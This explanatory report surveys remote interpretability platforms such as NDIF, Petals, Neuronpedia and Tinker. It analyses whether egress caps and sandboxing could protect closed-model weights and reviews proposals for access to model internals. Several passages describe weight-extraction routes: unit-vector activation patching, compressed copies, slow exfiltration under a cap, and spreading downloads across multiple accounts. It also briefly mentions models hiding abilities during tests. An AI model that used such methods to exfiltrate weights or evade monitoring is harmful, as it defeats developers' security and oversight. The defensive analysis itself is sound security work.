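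Petals also reverses the usual problem of trust, because a volunteer reveals little by serving a stranger, but the researcher depends on every volunteer in the chain. A volunteer who hosts the first layers can reconstruct the prompt from the activations. A faulty or malicious server can also return wrong activations, which could be mistaken for a discovery in an interpretability experiment. Borzunov and colleagues suggest that servers could put down a deposit and lose it if someone proved their output wrong. They advise people with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or set up a private network.

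In a test with 14 real servers across Europe and North America, Petals ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second. Someone with a single A100 GPU could instead keep the weights in ordinary memory and load them into the GPU for every token, but would get at most 0.18 tokens per second. A later version of Petals reached up to 6 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B.

The package page still lists Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, which date from 2022 or 2023. A model works on the public network only while volunteers are hosting all its layers, so a researcher should check the project's monitoring page before planning an experiment around it.

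### Why editing is slower on Petals than on NDIF

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals and found similar speeds for plain inference, where a user just runs the model. NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations. They attribute this to Petals having to send activations to the user and back.

A rough calculation shows how much data this involves. Suppose a researcher patches one layer of Llama 3.1 70B for a batch of 32 prompts, each 15 tokens long. The layer's output for the batch is

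$$32 \times 15 \times 8{,}192 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 7.9\ \text{megabytes}.$$

Petals compresses activations to about half that size. At 100 megabits per second, downloading one layer's activations takes about 0.3 seconds and uploading the edited version takes another 0.3, so editing all 80 layers in one run would add about 50 seconds. For the same experiment on NDIF, the user uploads a short program and downloads 32 scores.

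Plain text generation avoids most of this traffic because each new token needs only one activation vector at each step along the chain. That vector is 16 kilobytes before compression and takes about a millisecond to send. The delay comes mainly from the number of trips and the distance between servers.

Measurements in the Petals paper fit this explanation. On the simulated network of 12 servers, cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second left the generation speed unchanged at 1.24 tokens per second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 then cut it to 0.57. But with 64 sequences processed together, the bandwidth cut alone reduced the speed from 180 tokens per second to 67. Patching a batch of prompts resembles this large-batch case.

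Running code on NDIF's servers therefore helps only if the code makes the results smaller. A researcher who saves the full output of all 80 layers for the same 32 prompts has to download about 630 megabytes, which also takes 50 seconds.

### Choosing from a menu

Visitors to Neuronpedia choose from prepared tools on a website or call the same functions from a program, so they don't need to send any code. Many of these tools work with features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned to pick out in a model's activations. Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, and many have a short explanation of what they seem to represent. According to Neuronpedia, visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors, either by the meaning of their explanations or by running their own text through a model to see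 which ones activate.

To steer a model, the visitor picks a feature or supplies a vector, sets a strength and enters a prompt, and the site returns the steered answer.

Visitors can also generate circuit graphs, which Anthropic calls attribution graphs. These show features as points and the estimated influence of one feature on another as lines. Neuronpedia's example uses Gemma 2 2B and a prompt about Dallas. If a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph might show a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Anthropic, whose fellows led development of the open-source tool used to make the graphs, cautions that they only partially reveal a model's steps. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced steering for the graphs in August 2025. Visitors have since been able to change a feature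 and check whether the answer changes as expected from the graph.

Neuronpedia is active. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, had six posts between April and October 2026, and in November the site added pages for 8.6 million individual neurons from nine models. Its models include DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, but a listed model may not have every tool. In one collection from November 2025, Neuronpedia marked live inference and steering as enabled for Llama 3.1 8B but not for Qwen 2.5 7B. None of the tools on its home page copies activations from one prompt to another, so the Louvre experiment would still need something like nnsight.

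Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched Ember, a commercial service of this kind, in December 2024. It offered Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Customers could strengthen a feature with a single command, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let an automatic mode choose the features and strengths. They could also make steering conditional, for example by strengthening a refusal feature whenever another feature detected an attempt to get around the model's safety training. Goodfire built a simple financial sentiment classifier from three features, and it was right 75% of the time.

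Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows that such a simple control can hide factual errors. The company asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, the answer contained a few pirate expressions, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6, most facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. By 1.4, every factual claim was wrong. Claude, which graded the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave a high score, so a researcher who saw only the scores would have concluded that strong steering worked well.

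Goodfire also withheld about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, because they were harmful or never activated. Safety researchers could ask for the full set. This filtering is reasonable for a public product, but it could distort a study of harmful behaviour, since the missing features might be the relevant ones.

In February 2026, Goodfire deprecated Ember's API and public demo. It now promotes Silico, a platform for companies that build models. Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B remains available on Neuronpedia, so researchers can still study the same features, though code written for Ember won't run there unchanged. A study that depends on a hosted service is easier to repeat later if the service has published its components.

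### A new engine with fixed access points

In January 2026, Neuronpedia reported using nnsight for many of its models. By August it had built its own software, interp-engine, which Lin released as open source (*Introducing*, 2026). The site now uses interp-engine for all its production work, including steering and circuit graphs.

interp-engine gives researchers 34 standard points where they can read or change activations, with the same names in every supported model. It runs on vLLM, the fast serving program that the vLLM-Lens plugin also uses. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, a single generation that also recorded what the activations represented finished about seven times as fast. The larger figure probably reflects many requests running together, which is what a public website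 needs, while a researcher running one prompt at a time should expect something closer to the smaller one. Lin compared the engine's output with that of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other tools.

interp-engine is software to install, so a researcher still needs GPUs or a host willing to run it. Its named points resemble Garçon's, and they reach more of the model than Petals does. But a value that isn't at one of the 34 points is out of reach unless someone extends the engine, whereas nnsight's `.source` feature can reach individual operations inside a module.

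### Tinker: training from the researcher's own program

Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, is a service for training open-weight models. As with Petals, the researcher's program stays on the researcher's machine. It prepares the data, determines what happens at each step and calls a few functions on the company's servers. The main ones are `forward_backward`, which runs a batch of examples and calculates gradients; `optim_step`, which uses the gradients to update the trained weights; `sample`, which generates text; and `save_state`, which saves the training progress.

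Tinker trains LoRA adapters and leaves the base model unchanged, so many users' training runs can share the same GPUs. Petals keeps the adapter on the researcher's machine, while Tinker keeps it on the server during training. Users can download the finished adapter and run it elsewhere with the base model, which is public.

Researchers can use their own training objective without sending its code to the server. Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token $t$, and let $L$ be a loss that the researcher calculates from these values. The server sends the values of $\ell_t$ to the researcher's machine, which works out how strongly the loss depends on each one and sends the answers back. The server can then find the gradient for the adapter's weights $\theta$ with the chain rule:

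$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t}\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta}.$$

The researcher's machine supplies the first factor and the server supplies the second. Only one number per token has to be sent in each direction, or about 4 kilobytes for 1,000 tokens. The activations of one layer of Llama 3.1 70B for the same text would be 16 megabytes.

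Tinker's users can change how a model behaves but can't look at its activations, so Tinker complements the other systems. For instance, a researcher could use Tinker to train a model to hide a piece of information, then download the adapter and use nnsight on other hardware to look for that information in the model's activations.

### What freedom costs the host

A request to steer a model on Neuronpedia consists of a prompt, a feature or vector, and a few settings. The host can check each of these with a few lines of code. A Petals server receives arrays of numbers, and Tinker receives tokens and the inputs to a short list of functions. These hosts still have to limit each user's computing, but they don't run users' programs, so they don't have to work out what those programs would do.

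nnsight's original intervention graph gave researchers far more freedom while remaining possible to inspect. The host could read the complete list of operations before running any of them, though a permitted operation could still use too much memory. With ordinary Python, no general method can determine in advance everything a program will do. The host has to confine the code, by isolating it and limiting its memory, running time and access to other software, or else trust the person who wrote it. Anthropic could trust its own staff. NDIF has the hardest job because it accepts code from people at many institutions and runs it on models that others are using at the same time.

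A menu avoids this work but limits researchers to the methods the host has already added. This is a serious restriction because the field's methods change every few months. For example, Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, in May 2026 and the Jacobian lens, another way of interpreting activations, in July. Menu users have to wait for the host to add a new method, while nnsight users can write it themselves, provided the server has enough memory and any extra trained components the method needs.

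Hosts can also combine the two approaches by putting a simple interface on top of a flexible system. Elhage and colleagues compared Garçon's probes to an assembly language and built a simpler interface on top of them for common experiments. Neuronpedia similarly used nnsight behind its website. A host that starts with a flexible system can offer newcomers a menu and let only vetted users run their own code, which isn't possible for a host that builds only the menu.

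Restricting code mainly protects the host's computers and other users, and does much less to limit what the results reveal. For example, Petals runs none of the researcher's code, but it returns any activations the researcher requests from between layers.

| System | Who holds the weights | Where the researcher's code runs | Do users share a loaded model? | What crosses the network | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
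| Garçon | Anthropic | On the model's server | They could, among colleagues | Python functions in, saved values out | Internal tool described in 2021 |
| Petals | Volunteers, several layers each | On the researcher's machine | Yes | Activations and gradients, in both directions | Offers models from 2022–23, if volunteers serve them |
| NDIF | NDIF | On the model's server | Yes | Code in, saved values out | Operating, with models up to DeepSeek R1 |
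| Neuronpedia | The site's operators | Not needed, because the site provides the tools | Yes | Prompts and settings in; text, scores and graphs out | Operating, with models up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Ember | Goodfire | On the customer's machine, calling fixed functions | Probably | Prompts and feature settings in, text and feature values out | Deprecated in February 2026 |
| Tinker | Thinking Machines Lab | On the researcher's machine, calling fixed functions | Yes, with separate adapters | Training data in; token probabilities, text and adapters out | Launched in October 2025 |

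## Could a platform of this kind keep secret weights secret?

A developer could probably adapt NDIF's design to protect the weights of a very large model. The developer would have to limit what researchers take away and isolate their code much more strictly than NDIF needs to. NDIF's record doesn't show whether this would work, because NDIF has never had to keep weights secret. According to NDIF, "All models are open for public use".

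### What NDIF protects now

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the term "safe co-tenancy" for the arrangements that let strangers share one loaded model. These arrangements stop users from disturbing one another's experiments and enforce the download permissions that developers set on Hugging Face.

None of this hides the weights, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to parameters among nnsight's key features on their project page. The host of a closed model would have to remove that feature, which would rule out work such as Prakash and colleagues' analysis of attention heads. A host could offer such calculations as ready-made functions, but researchers would then have to ask the host for each new one.

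The permission check would need replacing too, because it relies on nnsight downloading the model's description. That description gives the name and shape of every part of the model. Developers of closed models often keep these details secret along with the weights. Even without the description, the length of a single activation vector reveals the model's width, and nnsight's `.source` feature displays the code of individual modules. A host would have to decide how much of this information researchers could see. It could give them a simplified description with standard names, much as nnterp and interp-engine do for open models, and check researchers' identity on the server instead of relying on a download to their laptops.

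### The proposal from NDIF's director

David Bau outlined how the design could serve closed models in a short July 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*. He objects to closed models because they keep outside scientists from examining the most important systems, and to open models because they can't be withdrawn. His example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer could do nothing about the copies that people used to make sexual abuse imagery. If researchers could study the internals of a hosted model, they would get most of what a download offers, and the developer could still update the model or take it offline.

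In a footnote, Bau argues that a host could keep the weights secret with contracts that forbid users to extract them and a limit on how much data leaves its machines (egress). Bau expects researchers to tolerate a low limit because nnsight lets them do "the full range of legitimate work" on the server and download very little. The host could then set the limit so low, relative to the model's size, that copying the weights would take "many months or years" even with all users' bandwidth combined, and a vigilant host would notice long before the copying finished.

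Bau also wants some of the hosts to be neutral. Companies that build on a model have secrets of their own, such as their fine-tuning data, and hesitate to share them with a developer who may become a competitor. He proposes the NSF-funded service as the first neutral host. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, by contrast, encourage commercial providers to build the approach into their own products.

Security depends heavily on who hosts the model. If a neutral organization does, a second set of machines and administrators has to keep the weights safe. If the developer does, the weights stay where they are, but the developer can see every experiment, including those designed to find faults in its model. Bau's memo doesn't resolve this conflict, though a neutral organization could perhaps manage the accounts and requests while the developer kept the hardware.

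### How much work fits under a cap?

Suppose a host kept Llama 3.1 405B secret and let all its users together download 5 gigabytes a day. If $W$ is the size of the model at two bytes per weight and $C$ the daily cap, the shortest possible time for copying it is

$$T = \frac{W}{C} = \frac{810\ \text{GB}}{5\ \text{GB per day}} = 162\ \text{days}.$$

Averaged over a day, this cap is about 0.46 megabits per second. An uncapped connection of 100 megabits per second could carry the same weights in 18 hours.

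Such a limit would be practical only if researchers could work under it. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers. The sizes below assume two bytes for each activation or vocabulary score and four bytes for any other number.

| What the researcher downloads | Size | How many fit into 5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One activation-patching score | 4 bytes | 1.25 billion |
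| One token's activations after one layer | 33 kilobytes | about 150,000 |
| A trained yes-or-no probe | 66 kilobytes | about 76,000 |
| The most likely word at every layer and position of a 1,000-token prompt | 0.5 megabytes | about 9,900 |
| One layer's activations for the whole prompt | 33 megabytes | about 150 |
| Scores for the entire vocabulary at every position | 257 megabytes | 19 |
| Every layer's activations for the whole prompt | 4.1 gigabytes | 1 |
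| A billion activation vectors from one layer | 33 terabytes | none (it would take 18 years) |

The cap would hardly affect patching, ablation, steering or probing. But saving every layer's activations for a single long prompt would use more than four-fifths of the daily allowance shared by all users.

The European pilot received just over 700 requests on its busiest day. If demand were similar, each request would get about 7 megabytes, which is enough for one token's activations at all 126 layers, but not for one layer's activations across a 1,000-token prompt.

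Bau is therefore right about what the server can compute, but too optimistic about how people work. The pilot participants who put up with very slow downloads may have saved so many activations out of habit, or because they didn't yet know what they were looking for. In exploratory work, researchers often plot raw activations in several ways before they find a summary worth calculating. Under a cap, they would have to go back to the server to try each new idea.

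A private workspace on the server would help. Researchers could store activations there, plot them, train a sparse autoencoder on them, and download only pictures or a few numbers. The host would need more storage and would run more of the users' software, but the daily cap could stay small.

If nearly everyone worked this way, the cap could be much lower than 5 gigabytes. At 50 megabytes a day, each of 700 requests could return about 71 kilobytes, enough for a trained probe or several thousand patching scores. Copying the model would take 16,200 days, or 44 years. The protection a cap gives therefore depends mainly on whether researchers can work without raw activations.

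### What a cap doesn't stop

The 162-day figure is for a thief who copies every weight at full precision. A copy at one byte per weight would take 81 days, and one at half a byte would take 41. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats compressed copies as a serious threat, but still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

New models often come in a compact format already. DeepSeek V4-Pro has about four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but the same cap would protect its 865 gigabytes of weights only 11 days longer. So a host should base its cap on the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, not on the number of parameters.

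The 5-gigabyte daily cap gives small models little protection. Somebody could copy a model with 70 billion parameters in four weeks and one with 8 billion in just over three days. To protect the 8-billion-parameter model for 162 days, the host would have to lower the cap to about 100 megabytes a day. Bau's argument is about "very large" closed models, and it doesn't apply to the small, cheap versions that many developers sell alongside their best ones.

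A thief may also want only part of a model. Five gigabytes is about 0.6% of Llama 3.1 405B, far too little to run it, but a valuable part can be much smaller than that. The LoRA adapter in the NDIF paper takes up 131 kilobytes at two bytes per number. If a company's valuable work were an adapter for a public model, no practical cap on downloads would protect it.

The limit also has to apply to all users together. If each of 100 accounts could download 5 gigabytes a day, their combined allowance would cover the whole model in less than two days. Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, but a total cap works even when those checks fail.

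Delay is only useful if someone is monitoring usage. A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out everyone else, and the host would notice quickly. A thief who took only a tenth of it to blend in would need about four and a half years. That may be long enough for a developer worried about competitors, since the model would be out of date by then. It's less reassuring if the model is dangerous, because an old model can still do harm and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

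Downloaded outputs and activations can reveal information about the weights that produced them, even though they contain no parameters. A cap on the total data leaving the data centre at least limits this kind of leak too. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything, whatever the method.

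### Running strangers' code beside the weights

That guarantee holds only if all outgoing data passes through the cap. On a remote-internals platform, researchers' programs run inside the system being capped, so the host must make sure they can't disable or bypass the cap.

NDIF now runs users' own Python code on shared models, a practice its builders had called unsafe in Anthropic's Garçon. Since version 0.5.16, released in January 2026, the library has sent functions as source text instead of bytecode so that the user's laptop and the server can run different versions of Python, according to NNsight. The same update lets users send their own modules when the server doesn't have them. This is convenient for researchers, but it puts more unfamiliar code on the machines that hold the model.

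*National Deep Inference Fabric*, NDIF's guide to its server software, gives instructions for running the system as a set of Docker containers, which separate programs from one another and from the rest of the machine. It doesn't describe a sandbox for users' experiments. The guide is for people who want to work on the software, so it may leave such protections out, and NDIF's production servers may have more of them.

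Containers alone wouldn't keep the weights secret, because the user's code runs as a thread inside the program that runs the model. A container around that program could protect other programs and block the network, but the weights would still be inside with the user's code. Separating the two would require running the user's code in a second, confined process that receives only the activations the user may see and sends back any changes. This would slow down experiments that read or change many values, though probably by much less than sending the values over the internet, as Petals does.

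NDIF can't rely on Ray, the system it uses to distribute work across machines, to keep weights secret. Ray's developers say operators are responsible for security and isolation, and advise them to give only trusted people access to tools such as Ray Jobs, which submits programs to a cluster.

PySyft, a similar platform, lets people analyse data that stays on someone else's server by sending Python functions to it. Versions up to 0.9.5 had a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to releasealert.dev's *OpenMined/PySyft*. Users with few privileges could submit functions, and somebody had to approve each one before it ran. But the software didn't check the code for dangerous operations such as opening files or running commands, and it ran approved functions inside the server's own process without proper isolation. Human approval was a weak safeguard, since a reviewer can easily miss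 a harmful line in a long program. The case doesn't show that NDIF has the same flaw, but it does show that a platform built to keep data private can still fail to isolate the code it runs.

A host with secret weights might prefer to give up some flexibility. It could go back to a list of permitted operations, as in nnsight's original format. It could then refuse any request that reads parameters, and work out the size of each result before running anything. Loops and conditions would become awkward again, but that may be acceptable for a closed model. A fixed set of functions, like Tinker's, would restrict users even more.

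The host would also have to apply the cap to everything that leaves the server, not just saved values. Data can leave in the printed text and error reports that nnsight returns. It can also leave through a feature of the January 2026 update, which lets the server pause a job, have the researcher's laptop run part of the code and receive the values the laptop produces.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends several simple rules for outgoing traffic, including that every message leaving the server must answer an incoming request and that messages must follow fixed formats. On a research platform, a fixed format could mean that a patching job returns only a list of scores. A job that pauses to exchange values with a laptop would fit badly with both rules, so a secure version of the platform would probably have to do without that feature.

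### What security specialists recommend

The usual starting point for this subject is a 2024 report on securing model weights by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization. It defines five security levels, the highest of which should withstand the most capable state attackers. It recommends, among other things, keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access to them, and hardening the interfaces through which people use a model. A remote-internals platform is one of these interfaces, and is much more powerful than a chat page. The advice to keep the weights on few systems is also a reason not to send them to a neutral host.

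*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) gives detailed requirements for the highest security level. It requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the protected zone that holds a model's weights, which it calls a Weight Enclave. Each organization sets its own limit, based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that copying the weights would take unacceptably long.

To make a low limit workable, the standard suggests processing results inside the enclave before sending them out, for example by combining them or extracting only the necessary information. Systems that need large amounts of data can also go inside the enclave. This is very close to Bau's proposal and supports the central part of his case, that a server-side experiment returning one score can work under a tight limit on outgoing data.

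However, the standard is stricter than Bau's memo about enforcement. The memo proposes bandwidth limits but doesn't specify what would enforce them. If the server that runs users' code also enforced the limit, a program that took control of the server could remove it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds when other defences fail or nobody detects the attack. The standard adds monitoring, which includes counting the data that leaves and searching for information hidden in ordinary-looking traffic. Its examples of processing inside the enclave concern an organization's own outputs and experiments, so they don't address the added risk of letting outsiders run programs there.

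Anthropic already limits outbound data (egress) to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The company announced the controls in May 2025, with other protections for Claude Opus 4, and said it was aiming for limits low enough that an attacker would probably be caught before copying all the weights. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

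A commercial service also has to send out far more data than a research platform. At about four bytes per token, a billion tokens of uncompressed text come to 4 gigabytes, and a popular chatbot produces far more than that in a day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests two ways of reducing the flow. Text compresses very well and weights generally don't, so a provider can compress its answers and set a stricter limit without hurting customers. The provider could also set the tightest limits on its most capable models, which would only answer short questions from a weaker model outside. The weaker model would then write the full text for the user.

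Compression would probably help less with activations, which, like weights, are long lists of numbers. But short answers suit interpretability very well. For example, a researcher might test whether patching each layer at each position of a ten-token prompt changes the model's answer. If that takes 1,260 patches, the yes-or-no results fit into 158 bytes.

For a laboratory that already serves the public, the researchers' code is a bigger risk than the extra downloads. The laboratory could run a separate copy of the model for researchers and limit that copy's output to far less data than its chatbot sends out. But the researchers would run their own programs alongside the weights, which a chatbot's customers, who send text, have no reason to do.

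A host could test its defences on an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B, so that no secret weights are at risk. It could treat the model's weights as confidential, impose a cap, and pay outside specialists to try to extract them through the research interface. The host could then measure how much had leaked by comparing what the specialists recovered with the public files.

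## What access to closed models' internals have researchers asked for?

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, introduced the term "structured access". In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their AI systems instead of publishing them. The arrangement has to stop people from using the model for harm and from modifying or reverse engineering it to escape the restrictions. Shevlane preferred cloud services to software on users' own computers because they give the developer more control.

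The proposal's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which researchers could prompt and later fine-tune. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the proposal, Shevlane also asked whether outsiders could do low-level interpretability research without receiving the parameter values. They would submit code and get back results, as in privacy-preserving analysis of health data. NDIF now works this way with open models. Shevlane also wanted laboratories to offer checkpoints from training and to give researchers deeper access than paying customers get. The summary left open how much of a model's internals a developer could expose before an attacker could steal the model.

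### What did researchers need in 2023?

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out which kinds of access researchers use. They collected safety papers that five companies and research groups, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published since 2020, then added relevant papers that cited them. For each of the resulting 66 papers, they recorded which models the researchers had studied and what access they had used. They also interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five kinds:

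| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | Research that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send many prompts automatically, see the scores of possible next tokens, control how the model picks one | Most evaluations; robustness research needs the scores |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, sometimes with a custom objective or reinforcement learning | Alignment and robustness, and some evaluations |
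| Inspecting | Read weights, activations or gradients, or run calculations on them | Interpretability; robustness research uses gradients |
| Modifying | Change weights or activations | Interpretability |
| Information and related models | Learn about the architecture and training data, compare checkpoints or models of different sizes | Alignment, and evaluations that try to explain a behaviour |

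None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on a developer's programming interface (API), while five of the 15 evaluation papers did. Of the interpretability papers, 14 studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine used open models, and two combined several kinds of access.

The sample favours insiders, because 30 of the 66 papers came directly from the five organizations. It is therefore a better guide to what each method requires than to how many outsiders want to use it. Some idea of the demand comes from the interviews, where seven academics described access as a major factor in which projects they could pursue. One interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of variables, such as names that stand for other words. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models available at the time struggled, which made it doubtful whether their mechanisms were worth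 studying. Open models have since improved a great deal, but the same problem arises whenever a behaviour appears only in the newest closed models.

Interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could support interpretability while keeping the internals secret. One thought researchers could map where a computation happens, using methods such as causal tracing, without seeing the exact numbers. Another objected that this would still reveal how many components a model has and how large they are. Bucknall and Trager distinguish between using a value and seeing it, since a researcher can train a probe on activations, or set a component to zero, without seeing the original values.

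They recommended that developers build "research APIs" with five features: more information about the models, output scores with control over sampling, continued access to old versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. Trusted researchers would get the more sensitive features, and an independent board could decide case by case. They left out reading and changing internals because the internals are sensitive and the methods were immature. Most interpretability research would therefore be impossible on the service they recommended, even though they had found that it needs the most access. That was defensible in 2023, when one interviewee said that no interpretability method was ready to support confident claims about safety. The work on models with 70 billion parameters or more has since weakened the argument that the methods are immature, but the internals are still just as sensitive.

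### Why tests of outputs may not be enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make a stronger demand. Their 21 authors include David Bau, NDIF's director. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments increasingly rely on audits to show whether AI systems are safe and to explain their decisions.
2. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the audit can find failures but can't show that there are none.
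3. Access to internals gives auditors better ways to find failures, trace their causes and uncover hidden capabilities.
4. Developers can provide this access without letting the weights leave their servers.
5. Audits that are meant to be rigorous should therefore go beyond black-box access.

To support the second step, Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor's choice of prompts biases the results. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve these problems, because its explanations often don't match its actual reasoning.

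The third step depends partly on gradients, which show an auditor how to change an input to make a failure more likely. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from open models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. This shows how powerful gradients are, but also that outsiders could find serious weaknesses without access to the target's internals. Fine-tuning provides a more direct reason for deeper access, because training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety measures and expose abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

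Casper and colleagues also give an example of how internals could help to show that a problem is absent. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be pandering to the politics the user had claimed. The logic is sound, but an auditor is unlikely to get this result. A capable model will almost certainly represent something the user has just said, whether or not it panders, so the auditor would still need an intervention to find out whether it does.

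The main objection to such access is that auditors could leak the model or the developer's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other fields manage similar risks. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face legal penalties. For remote work, Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any white-box method on a model but not copy its parameters. An interface like nnsight closely fits this description if it prevents copying.

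They concede that this is hard to guarantee. Withholding the weights isn't enough, because products of weights and activations can reveal them. With an interface that lets users change activations, the attack is simple. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a secret matrix $W$. A researcher replaces the input with $e_i$, a list of zeros with a single 1 in position $i$. The output is then

$$W e_i = \text{column } i \text{ of } W.$$

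Repeating this for every position reproduces the whole matrix, so a host couldn't hide the weights just by removing nnsight's commands for reading parameters. But the stolen columns contain as many numbers as the matrix, so a limit on outgoing data would slow this attack as much as it would slow direct copying.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests, and that someone else should settle the dispute. They also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests, which no interface to the model can supply.

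### Who gets what, and for how long?

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, treat access as three choices: which part of a model to share, what people may do with it, and which people get it. For example, a developer might let the public send prompts but let only a few auditors read activations. Kembery and colleagues criticize the common view of access as a single scale from closed to open, because more access doesn't make every use easier, or every risk greater, at a steady rate. They want companies to test how each form of access changes a model's dangers, and to publish the criteria for granting it. They mostly set out a research programme and acknowledge that evidence about actual risks and benefits is scarce.

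The most specific proposal is about tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
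| Access to the model | Prompts and outputs, written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without harmlessness training, the option to switch off safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and output scores; fine-tuning with a custom objective; full access to the filters |
| Information | Sensitive topics included in or excluded from training, the system prompt and tools, statements about internal tests, safety measures and how well they work | Detailed test methods, settings used when running the model, non-public configurations for tools and data | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, the filters' thresholds, staff access rules |
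| Time | At least 20 business days | Also at least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a model's release depends on the evaluation or when privacy-preserving tools make white-box access safe. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for companies today.

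Only AL3 clearly requires access to internals. AL2 is confusing because Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box access, which they elsewhere say includes neuron activations, but they list nothing deeper than token probabilities and fine-tuning under AL2 itself. An evaluator promised AL2 therefore couldn't count on receiving activations.

### What does the European Code require?

The three levels are meant to clarify the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. Companies can follow the Code or show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026, which can include demanding access to the models.

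Under the Code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. In the wording Charnock and colleagues quote, this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. In their reading, companies may provide activations to reduce the risk of a model hiding its abilities during tests. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, quote the Code's promise of "sufficient access, information, time and resources" for evaluators. They read this as including internal components where appropriate, and neither paper reads the Code as giving every evaluator a right to internals.

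The match between the levels and the Code is also somewhat circular. Charnock and colleagues based AL2 largely on what companies had already provided, and put internals in AL3 partly because outside evaluators hadn't yet tried white-box access on closed models. A company that refuses to share activations thus helps keep them out of the "state of the art". The levels are supposed to change as practice does, but that requires some company to provide more access first.

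The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people wrote several of them. Benjamin Bucknall worked on the 2023 study, the 2024 audit paper and the paper on access governance, and Stephen Casper co-wrote the paper that defines the three levels.

### RUSI's framework for managing the risks

Hurel and her co-authors wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, which published it in May 2026. It draws on 39 experts from AI laboratories, evaluation organizations, cybersecurity, government and civil society. They contributed through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and through individual consultations. Google supported the project. The framework covers outside evaluators' access to closed models, but not regulators'.

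Hurel and colleagues list seven risks:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights or trains an imitation on the model's outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden backdoor.
- **Jailbreaks:** someone gets round the safety measures without changing the model.
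- **Accidental exposure:** a mistake makes sensitive material available.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account still works after the evaluation has ended.

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible result of these.

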